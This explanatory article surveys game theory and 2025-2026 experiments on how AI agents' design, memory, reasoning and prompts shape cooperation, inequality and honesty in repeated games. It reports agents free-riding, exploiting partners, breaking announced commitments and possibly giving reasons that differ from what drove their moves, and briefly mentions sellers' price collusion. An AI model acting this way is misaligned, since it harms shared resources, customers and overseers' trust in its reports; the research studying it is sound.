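# How the design and incentives of AI agents shape cooperation, inequality and honesty in repeated games

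## What is a repeated game between AI agents, and how are its results measured?

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each can react to what the others did in earlier rounds. Economists, biologists and political scientists use these games to study how parties with their own interests come to cooperate or fail to. Computer programs have played them since the early 1980s, and today many of the players are AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal set by a person or company. Researchers observe whether these agents keep cooperating, how evenly they share what they earn, and whether they do what they said they would.

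Repeated games between AI agents are of practical interest because software increasingly deals with other software. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes online markets where agents search, compare and buy on behalf of consumers, so each agent's results depend on how the others behave over time. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with limited capacity. An assistant that sends as many requests as it can does well for its user, but if most assistants do so, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants cannot negotiate with one another, and they act too fast for a person to approve each step. This is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting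 selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

### Two firms that meet every week

Suppose two delivery firms, A and B, each have an AI agent that decides every Monday whether to share spare lorry space with the other firm. If both agents share space (cooperate), each firm earns 3. If both hold back (defect), each firm earns 1. If only one shares, its firm earns 0 and the other earns 5.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied social dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard in the 1980s. Suppose the firms meet only once. If B shares, A earns 5 by holding back and 3 by sharing. If B holds back, A earns 1 by holding back and 0 by sharing. A earns more by holding back whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so two self-interested agents earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by sharing.

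Meeting every week changes the sum. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another week follows, and suppose that B's agent plays a strategy known as grim trigger: it cooperates until A defects once, and from then on it defects for ever. A's agent then has two expected totals to compare:

- Keep cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

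Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ, the chance of another week, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If that chance is 0.9, cooperating earns an expected total of 30 and defecting earns 14. If it is 0.4, cooperating earns 5 and defecting about 5.7, so A's agent does better by defecting immediately. Raising the reward for joint cooperation from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to 0.25, so whoever sets the payoffs can make cooperation the better choice even when the relationship is likely to be short.

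Researchers often use a discount factor instead of a chance that the game ends. This is a number below 1 that sets how much players value next round's payoff relative to this round's. The choice makes little mathematical difference (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997, revised version). The values used in experiments with AI agents vary a good deal. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to make agents cooperate, gives each round a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how agents' recall affects cooperation, sets the discount factor at 0.99. If both figures are read as the chance of another round, the games last 5 and 100 rounds on average, so the same one-round temptation matters much less relative to future payoffs in the second.

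If everyone knows in advance which round is the last, theory predicts that fully rational agents will defect in every round. Cooperating in the last round can't bring about later cooperation, so both agents defect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the round before won't affect what happens next either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people rarely carry the reasoning that far. They tend to cooperate for most of a long game and defect near the end.

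Which prediction applies therefore depends on what the agents know about when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had language models play exactly 15 rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. The prompt gave the current round number but no hint of when play would stop. The first release of the paper still compared the models' play with constant defection, the prediction for a game with a known ending. A correction withdrew that comparison, though the moves in the transcripts were the same in both versions. Steady cooperation had looked like a departure from rational play, but it may be rational if each player thinks the game is likely enough to continue.

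### A partner that forgives

Grim trigger never forgives a defection, so it is useful as a benchmark but impractical as a strategy. Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit-for-tat won. It also won a second tournament of 63 entries, whose entrants had all seen the earlier results. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, and being easy for other players to understand.

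But a forgiving partner is easier to exploit. Against tit-for-tat, A's agent can defect once and earn 5, get 0 the next week while B retaliates, and then return to cooperation. This beats steady cooperation when 5 is more than 3 + 3δ, where δ is the chance of another week, so it pays off when δ is below about 0.67. With the same payoffs, a δ of 0.6 is enough for a grim partner to deter A's agent from defecting, but not for a tit-for-tat partner.

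Tit-for-tat's reputation has also declined since the 1980s. Two decades later, it finished fourteenth of fifty in a tournament built to resemble Axelrod's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. It does badly when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players each have even a small chance of making the wrong move, one mistake sets off a long chain of retaliation, and over a long game their average payoff falls from 3 towards 2.25, the same as if they chose each move by coin toss. More generous versions, which let some defections pass, cope better with occasional errors. How well any strategy does depends on the other strategies it meets, which matters whenever the players are AI agents of different makes.

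### Why theory leaves the outcome open

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Repeated games usually have a great many equilibria, so showing that cooperation can last does not show that it will. The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it, shows that if players care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

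Some of these equilibria are unequal. Suppose A's agent cooperates in odd weeks and defects in even weeks, while B's agent cooperates every week, and any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection by both. With a 0.9 chance of another week, A can expect about 39 and B about 16. B's agent still has no better reply. If it defects in a week when A cooperates, it earns 5 once and then 1 a week, for an expected total of 14. The pattern remains an equilibrium as long as the chance of another week is above roughly 0.84. Permanent defection by both sides is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, one form of reputation system, mediators and contracts can each support cooperation among rational players, but note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them.

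An agent that is unsure of its partner's strategy needs a slightly higher δ for cooperation to be the better choice. The 0.5 threshold assumed that A's agent knew it faced grim trigger. If it instead thinks grim trigger and constant defection are equally likely, the threshold rises to 0.6. At δ = 0.9, a 6% chance that B plays grim trigger is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 human players and found high cooperation only where cooperating was the better choice even for a player with strong doubts about the partner. The mere possibility of lasting cooperation was not enough. Where it existed, about 49% of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game, against 14% where it did not.

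So the rules and payoffs allow a wide range of outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the players believe and how they respond to each other. This means an AI agent's make-up (its model, training, memory, instructions and goal) can matter as much as the incentives it faces.

### Larger groups and changing partners

Most other games in this research stretch the same conflict over more players or over time.

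In the public goods game, each member of a group either puts a unit of money into a common pot or keeps it. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among everyone, including members who put nothing in. *CoopEval* and *The Memory Curse* both use three players and a multiplier of 1.5. Each player ends with 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider ends with 2 and leaves the two contributors with 1 each. If the multiplier stays fixed, contributors get back less of their own money in larger groups. Willis and colleagues use a multiplier of 2, so a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Punishment also becomes harder to target, because a player who stops contributing to hurt a free-rider hurts everyone else as well.

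The common-pool resource game adds a stock that can run out, such as a forest or a fishery. Willis and colleagues let each player take either a restrained share or double that in every round, after which the stock regrows. Taking double directly reduces what players can earn later, even if nobody punishes it. With four players and a full stock of 16, the restrained share is 2 and the double share is 4. If all four players take 2, the remaining 8 grows back to 16. If one player takes 4 instead, the next round starts with 13.5, and if two players do, it starts with 10. If all four do, the stock is empty after one round and nobody earns anything again.

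In each round of the donor game, one player, the donor, can give up a small amount so that another player gains a larger one. The two may never meet again, so the donor can't count on the recipient to return the favour. But a third player who knows that the donor has helped others may help it later, which is called indirect reciprocity. The continuation probability matters here as it did for the two firms, because a good reputation helps a player only if there are later rounds. In examples from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among agents, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 refused to help at a discount factor of 0.1 and helped at 0.5, and its written explanations gave this reason for its choices.

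Price-setting belongs to the same family. Two sellers who both keep prices high are cooperating with each other, and their customers pay for it.

### Two kinds of agent

A reinforcement learner starts without any understanding of the game. It tries actions and shifts towards those that brought high rewards, usually over a very large number of plays. Its final behaviour comes from the rewards its builders set and the partners it trained with. Tewolde and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that such learners tend to settle on defection when they learn separately in dilemmas without repetition.

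An LLM agent is a large language model that receives the rules, the history so far and a goal in ordinary text, and answers with an action or a message. The same model can play any game that a researcher can describe in words, without practice, whereas someone has to build a reinforcement learner for each game. A drawback is that an LLM agent's training text influences how it plays, and that text contains a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this familiarity is one reason their models did best in that game.

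An agent's instructions are part of its design. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own total points and showed it the last three rounds of play. An experimenter who gave the same model a friendly character or the full history would in effect be testing a different agent.

Most experiments query the model in every round, but Willis and colleagues query it only at the start. The model first writes a strategy in plain English, following an instruction to be either selfish or mindful of the group, and then turns that strategy into a short program that plays the whole game. The program takes the history of play as input, so it can still react to the other players. This method makes groups of hundreds practical and lets a developer read a strategy before using it. It measures something slightly different from round-by-round play, because the model chooses its strategy before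 seeing how the other players behave.

### Three meanings of "long run"

Claims about what agents do "in the long run" can refer to rounds, generations or training, and the difference is easy to miss.

A language model's parameters do not change while it plays a repeated game, but the history of play it receives grows each round. If the model acts less trusting by round 15, the cause is either the text it was given or chance, since these models do not always give the same answer to the same text.

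After each cycle of play, strategies that earned little are replaced by copies of those that earned more, or by agents that learned from them. Willis and colleagues model 512 users who each compare their earnings with those of a randomly chosen peer. Users are more likely to copy the peer's type of agent if the peer earned more. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, use a smoother version for a very large population, in which a strategy spreads whenever its payoff is above average.

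Training adjusts a model's parameters, which changes how the agent behaves in every later game. A reinforcement learner usually trains on the rounds it plays, whereas an LLM agent has had most of its training before the experiment begins.

Stability on one of these scales implies little about stability on the others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a group of agents that always cooperate will earn 3 each per round indefinitely. If one constant defector joins them, it earns 5 in every round, so imitators copy it, and the cooperators may be gone within some generations.

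### What researchers record

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of all choices that were cooperative. This is simple to count in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. In games with more than two possible moves, researchers have to decide which moves count as cooperative. *The Memory Curse* uses a strict definition and counts only the most cooperative move. Because the rate is an average, it doesn't show how cooperation changed during the game. A group could score 50% by cooperating fully for the first half and then not at all, or by wavering throughout.

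The count is reliable only if the moves were recorded correctly. In the first release of their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun capped the models' responses at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Some models reached the limit before giving an answer, and the software substituted a fixed action. This made the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, invalid, and the substituted moves contaminated the measurements in all the games.

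Total payoff is the sum of what all players earned. Since payoffs differ from game to game, Willis and colleagues rescale it so that 0 is the worst total the group could reach and 1 is the best. In their common-pool game with four players and 20 rounds, the worst total is 16 and the best is 168, which the group reaches by showing restraint for 19 rounds and using up the shared stock in the last. A group that shows restraint in all 20 rounds earns 160 and scores about 0.95. For common-pool games, researchers can also record survival, measured as the number of rounds the stock lasts or the share of games in which it is still there at the end.

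More cooperation does not always raise the group's total payoff. Willis and colleagues also use a game in which a group avoids a disaster if at least half its members pay towards prevention. In a group of four, two contributors are enough, so a third or fourth would give up money for no further benefit.

The usual measure of how equally gains are shared is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group receives everything. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between every pair of players' payoffs, with each pair counted twice, divided by 2 × n² × the average payoff, where n is the number of players. For example, if four agents earn 10, 10, 10 and 30, three pairs differ by 20, which gives 120 when each is counted twice. The average payoff is 15, so the divisor is 2 × 16 × 15 = 480, and the Gini coefficient is 120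 / 480 = 0.25. Payoff equality, defined as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, is 0.75.

With four agents, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.75, even if one agent takes everything. It also falls when every agent's payoff rises by the same amount. Giving each of the four agents an extra 10 for taking part lowers it from 0.25 to 0.15, although the gaps between their payoffs stay the same. Comparisons across games with different payoffs therefore need care.

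Honesty can be studied only in a game where agents can announce something. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's score and commits nobody to anything. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, such messages should carry no information between self-interested players, because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, and so would promise cooperation either way. Repeating the game gives promises some value, since a partner who remembers a lie can stop cooperating. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma includes cheap talk. Claims in their bluffing game are not cheap talk, because a rival can challenge them and a player caught bluffing loses 4 points.

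Commitment breaking is the share of announcements after which the agent does something else. Every mismatch counts, regardless of motive or harm, so an agent that announces defection and then cooperates has also broken a commitment. A vague message such as "I hope we can work together" doesn't commit the speaker to any move, so the experimenter must either have agents announce a specific move or decide afterwards what they meant.

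These measures can change independently of one another. The table shows what four simple patterns of play between firms A and B would produce over many weeks, calculated from the payoffs alone.

| Pattern of play | Cooperation rate | Average weekly payoff (A, B) | Gini | Commitment breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both promise to cooperate and do | 100% | 3, 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Both announce defection and defect | 0% | 1, 1 | 0 | 0% |
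| Both promise to cooperate; A defects every second week | 75% | 4, 1.5 | 0.23 | 25% |
| They take turns to defect and announce it truthfully | 50% | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

The pair that always defects has equal payoffs and is perfectly honest, but its joint payoff is the lowest possible in this game. The pair in which A cheats every second week has a higher cooperation rate than the pair that takes turns, and a higher joint payoff (5.5 a week against 5). Researchers who recorded only those two figures would rank the pair with cheating as the better outcome, even though firm B earns less in it than it would by taking turns.

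## Which features of an agent decide whether it keeps cooperating?

An agent's builder chooses its model, how much of the past it sees, whether it reasons before acting and what goal its prompt states. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 vary these choices, and most find large effects on cooperation. The effects often differ between models, and sometimes between games played by the same model.

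### How models react to a defection

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, first released in 2023 by Elif Akata and colleagues, was one of the earlier studies of this kind. According to *The Memory Curse*, the models it tested could cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. Not all later models react this way.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked each model for its next move in five situations: the opening round, and a later round after mutual cooperation, mutual defection, a defection by the partner alone or a defection by the model alone. They did this rather than watch the models play because two agents that cooperate from the start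 never show how they would respond to a defection. They asked each question 50 times and treated the share of cooperative answers as a probability. The five probabilities fully specify the strategy of an agent whose move depends only on the previous round. The prompt called the moves L and R, and said only that the game would last several rounds.

All five models kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. In the opening round, four always cooperated and Gemini did so in 41 of 50 trials. The table shows how they differed in handling a defection. Its last column, calculated from the inferred probabilities, gives what would happen if two copies of a model were cooperating and one defected once by mistake.

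| Model | Closest known strategy | Reaction to defection | Two copies after one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | Defects only if its partner alone defected in the last round | Take turns defecting for ever |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay, lose-shift | Defects after either player defects alone; cooperates in 21 of 50 trials after mutual defection | Cooperate again after 9 or 10 rounds on average |
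| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | Defects after any defection | Both defect for ever |
| GPT-5 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | Defects if its partner alone defected; cooperates in 27 of 50 trials after defecting alone | Cooperate again after about 3 rounds, if it always cooperates after mutual defection |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generous tit-for-tat | Lets a partner's defection pass in 13 of 50 trials | Cooperate again after about 4 rounds |

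Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Despite its name, Forgiver does not recover well from mistakes when it plays a copy of itself. After one copy defects by mistake, the other retaliates just as the first returns to cooperating. The first then retaliates in the following round, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 a round instead of the 3 it would earn from steady cooperation.

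Forgiver also fares badly against a partner that always defects. It alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3, the same as cooperation would earn, but the 5 comes first, so any chance that the game will end makes constant defection slightly better than cooperation. All five models' strategies were equilibria when the game had no chance of ending, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama still were when it had a 1% chance of ending after each round. Forgiver nonetheless did very well in tournaments between the inferred strategies, where the other entrants rarely defected first. Claude's strategy won 12 of 15 tournaments when strategies also met copies of themselves, and 11 of 15 when they did not.

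These strategies come from the models' answers to described situations, and they were barely tested in actual play. When Pal and colleagues had the models play one another for at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When the prompt said the game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. The other four cooperated even then, although defecting would have earned them more and the other player could no longer retaliate.

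### What a sentence in the prompt can change

The chance of another round is central to the theory of repeated games, but it had little effect on some of these models. Pal and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. At all four values, Claude played Forgiver and Llama played grim trigger, although Llama had been more generous when the prompt gave no figure. Llama seems to have responded to the mention of an ending but not to its likelihood. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the ending became more likely, as theory predicts, but neither played an equilibrium strategy at any of these values.

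The incentive to defect had a more consistent effect. In a version where mutual cooperation had a payoff of 10, Pal and colleagues raised both the payoff for mutual defection and the extra gain from exploiting a partner from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards constant defection, GPT-4o and Gemini became less forgiving, and Llama cooperated less after mutual defection, though the decline was uneven. Claude kept playing Forgiver until the payoff for mutual defection matched the payoff for mutual cooperation.

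Stating a goal changed the models' behaviour more than either of these. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly. Llama switched to grim trigger, while GPT-5 stayed close to win-stay, lose-shift. When told to "Be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated unconditionally. Cooperation rates are therefore hard to compare between experiments that state different goals. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, told their models to maximise their own points, whereas the basic prompt here only defined the final reward as the total number of points.

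### How much of the past the agent sees

*The Memory Curse* tested whether a longer record of play helps cooperation, as it might by letting an agent recognise a reliable partner. It showed seven open models between 0 and 80 past rounds. The record covered the moves of the agent's current partners, whereas the reputation records in the donor game describe how a player treated others. Two or three copies of one model, prompted to reason step by step and aim for long-term reward, played each other for up to 500 rounds. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game (in which one player entrusts something to another, who may not repay it) and the traveller's dilemma (in which two players name claims and the one with the lower claim gains an advantage).

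In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the record grew. The table gives cooperation rates for some of the 28, including two in which cooperation did not decline.

| Game and model | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 4% |
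| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26% | 89% | 8% |
| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 51% | 10% |

Cooperation was usually even lower when agents had no record of past rounds, because an agent that cannot see what its partner did cannot reward or punish it. In the combinations where cooperation declined, it was typically highest with five visible rounds or fewer.

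Many of the exceptions came from the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models almost always cooperated at every length from 1 to 80 rounds. No model was immune across all the games. GPT-OSS-120B was among those five, but its cooperation fell almost to zero in the public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in three of the games when shown at least one past round, but in the trust game its cooperation rate fell from 100% with one visible round to 33% with ten.

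*The Memory Curse* proposes that cooperation declines because defections accumulate in the prompt. On this account, one agent occasionally defects, the other retaliates, and both moves stay in the prompt for many rounds. The model then reads more defections before each decision and returns to cooperation less readily. To test whether the length of the text caused the decline, the experimenters kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried, so length alone cannot explain the decline. But any agent that rewards good behaviour, including a sensible one, would cooperate more after reading that its partner had nearly always cooperated.

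Pairing agents with different memories gave more direct evidence. When a copy of Llama-4-Scout that saw 80 rounds played the trust game with a copy that saw two, the long-memory copy cooperated 28 percentage points less often. Pal and colleagues found a similar reaction with much shorter memories. When Claude Sonnet 4 saw two past rounds instead of one, it defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

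*The Memory Curse* also links the decline to how the models reason about the future. In their written reasoning, cooperative words were rarer with long records than with short ones, while defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" were about equally common. The experimenters trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

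The improvement is striking, especially in games absent from the training examples, but it doesn't show that looking ahead was the cause. The experimenters chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. The near-perfect scores came from games between copies of the model, so they don't show whether it would still defend itself against a partner that kept defecting.

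### Whether the agent reasons before it acts

Some language models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared these "reasoning models" with conventional ones in a seven-player, 15-round public goods game.

In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed punishments and rewards. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away. Including the tokens set aside for sanctions, each agent would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody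 contributed anything.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues defined free-riding as contributing five tokens or fewer, and none of the four conventional models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B) ever did it. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment that inspired the design. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode in 69% of its decisions and o1-preview in 51%. Contributions in the o1-mini groups eventually fell to zero. o1-mini once explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff" because the group it had joined had no sanctions.

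Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons into categories. Agents in groups where cooperation grew appealed to the common good more often than agents in groups where it collapsed, by 63 percentage points. Agents in the groups where it collapsed referred more often to equilibrium play and free-riding. The reasons a model gives to justify a move may differ from what produced it.

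A more basic limit of the comparison is that reasoning models differ from conventional ones in much of their training, so the gap may have causes other than reasoning. The model o3-mini offers a cleaner test because it ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. But the highest setting also produced much more free-riding than the other two, at 30%, and average earnings of only 37 tokens, less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains the loss, since each punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three. The researchers could afford only one run at this setting and one of o1-preview, so neither result is very secure.

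The game also gave far-sighted agents less reason to cooperate than a repeated game between two firms would. Players' labels changed every round, so no player could track a partner's record or build a reputation. Sanctions within the round were the main selfish reason to contribute, and o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time.

Later evidence partly supports the finding. *The Memory Curse* tested the same models with and without written reasoning, which avoids the problem of comparing different models, and found that cooperation generally held up better without it. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it, but this was the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, so the gap overstates the usual effect. *The Memory Curse* also cites Li and Shirado (2025), *Spontaneous giving and calculated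 greed in language models*, as finding that reasoning models can cooperate less than others. However, GPT-5, which is also a reasoning model, opened with cooperation in all 50 trials in the study by Pal and colleagues, although the prompt there asked for a single letter with no explanation.

These results suggest that reasoning can lead an agent to defect, particularly when the reasoning focuses on the present round or past defections. They do not show that more reasoning always means less cooperation, since the trained version of Mistral-7B still reasoned before each move and cooperated nearly all the time.

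### The size of the numbers and the language of the prompt

In game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change how an agent should play. If it should cooperate when the stakes are 3 and 5 euros, it should also cooperate when they are 300 and 500 cents. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20. Copies of each model played prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds, a length announced in advance. The prompt described two suspects under interrogation, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 to keep as low as possible. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors ranging from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in total.

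All five models violated the prediction. Grok cooperated in 27% of its moves at the smallest scale and in 91% when the original penalties were doubled. GPT-5.4 Nano ranged from 44% to 68% and Gemini from 68% to 87%, while Claude and Qwen moved by less than ten points. The same change in scale often made some models cooperate more and others less, so averaging across models hid much of the effect. Individual models' rates varied by an average of 25 points across the ten scales, while the combined rate for all five varied by only 15. Most of the large changes occurred where the penalties were small fractions. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle decimals such as 0.02 differently from whole numbers, but their experiment cannot confirm this.

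The games also ran in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Models reacted about twice as strongly to scale in their most sensitive language as in their least sensitive one, and four of the five models reacted most strongly in English. Language may not be the reason for these differences, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues inherited this inconsistency from an earlier set of prompts and kept it so that results would be comparable.

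Each agent also received a one-line character, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, and GPT-5.4 Nano showed no clear difference. Qwen and Grok cooperated more as "selfish" agents at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated in 7% of moves as a "cooperative" agent and 80% as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the interrogation story, in which "cooperative" could mean helping the police. A character line is therefore a risky way to steer an agent unless someone tests it in the intended setting.

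In a symmetric two-player game, both agents earn the same in any round where they make the same move, so a gap can open only when one defects and the other cooperates. If A exploits B in three rounds out of ten and B exploits A in one, the gap comes from the two extra rounds in A's favour. Inequality within a pair therefore measures one-sided exploitation. Equal earnings don't show that the agents prefer fair outcomes, since a pair that defects in every round also earns equal amounts. In the study's games, the gap did not change detectably with the size of the payoffs, even though cooperation did.

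Han and colleagues also compared how much each agent's move depended on its own previous move and on its partner's. A tit-for-tat player responds only to its partner's previous move, but all five models depended more on their own. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. A high cooperation rate can therefore come from agents that are mostly repeating their own previous moves.

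### Cooperation that does not adapt

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined that possibility in a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes it out with a probability that the experimenter sets.

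If each player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 units unless disaster strikes, so with a probability p of disaster, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. The two outcomes are equal on average at p = 0.5. The group earns more on average by paying nothing when p is lower, and by paying exactly the target when p is higher.

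The experiment covered GPT-5.6 Luna and the same Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok models that Han and colleagues used, with six copies of one model in each group. All except Grok paid roughly an equal share at every risk from 10% to 100%. At zero risk, when the money protected nothing, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but Claude still paid 20.9 units on average, Gemini 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4. Extreme caution might explain the payments at low risk, but not those at zero risk. When people played the original version of this game, their groups reached the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%.

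Groups' success rates did not reflect how much their agents contributed. Gemini and Grok groups always reached the target, but Grok's agents kept contributing after the pool was full and lost 80% of what they could have earned. Qwen's agents usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Their groups reached the target in only 2% of games, though another 2 from each agent would have been enough.

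As in the prisoner's dilemma, stating the goal changed how much the models paid. When told that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, and Qwen paid much less. Grok hardly changed. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly paid more as the risk rose, going from a low 7.7 units at 10% risk to an equal share (20.1 units) at 90%. Removing moral language from the prompt without stating a goal had much less effect.

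Some models appeared to identify the better option but not act on it. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked whether meeting the target through equal shares or paying nothing and missing it would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but the agents that had answered the question then paid about the same at low and high risk.

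When playing with five players scripted to follow a fixed rule, all the models except Grok adjusted their payments mainly to what those players paid, while the risk level explained very little. The models played the most profitable strategy in only 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 that strategy was to pay the equal share, which they tended to pay anyway. Qwen and Grok continued to pay substantial sums after the group had reached the target or could no longer reach it.

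Agents that shared the burden exactly equally also had no surplus to cover a partner who gave less. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen earned more than its partners in these mixed groups, since everyone faces the same disaster risk and whoever contributes less keeps more. When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying higher earners within a single group of six, Qwen had the largest long-run share. In populations of 30, Gemini did better at moderate and high risk.

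### What an agent that plans ahead could do

In contrast to this record, Kang argues mathematically that agents which learn about their partners and plan ahead will settle into stable play without special training. The argument builds on a result in economics that players who learn from experience what their opponents are likely to do, and always choose the best reply, eventually play close to an equilibrium. Language models do not reliably choose the best reply because their outputs are partly random, so Kang models them as agents that randomly draw one plausible theory of the opponent's strategy and act on it. The probability of drawing a theory is proportional to how well it fits the moves so far. As evidence accumulates, the theories they draw become more accurate and their replies approach the best ones.

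Whether an agent keeps cooperating depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Against a partner that plays grim trigger, an agent that maximizes only its payoff in the current round defects, while one that also counts payoffs from future rounds cooperates if another round is likely enough. Kang proves that agents that predict only the next move still converge, but to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

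The stronger result assumes that the game goes on for ever, that every agent sees all past moves, and that the payoffs meet a technical condition that excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. It also assumes that the agent considers its partner's true strategy possible from the start. An agent that considers only partners who always cooperate or always defect will never identify tit-for-tat. An extension covers agents that do not know the payoffs in advance and learn them from noisy results.

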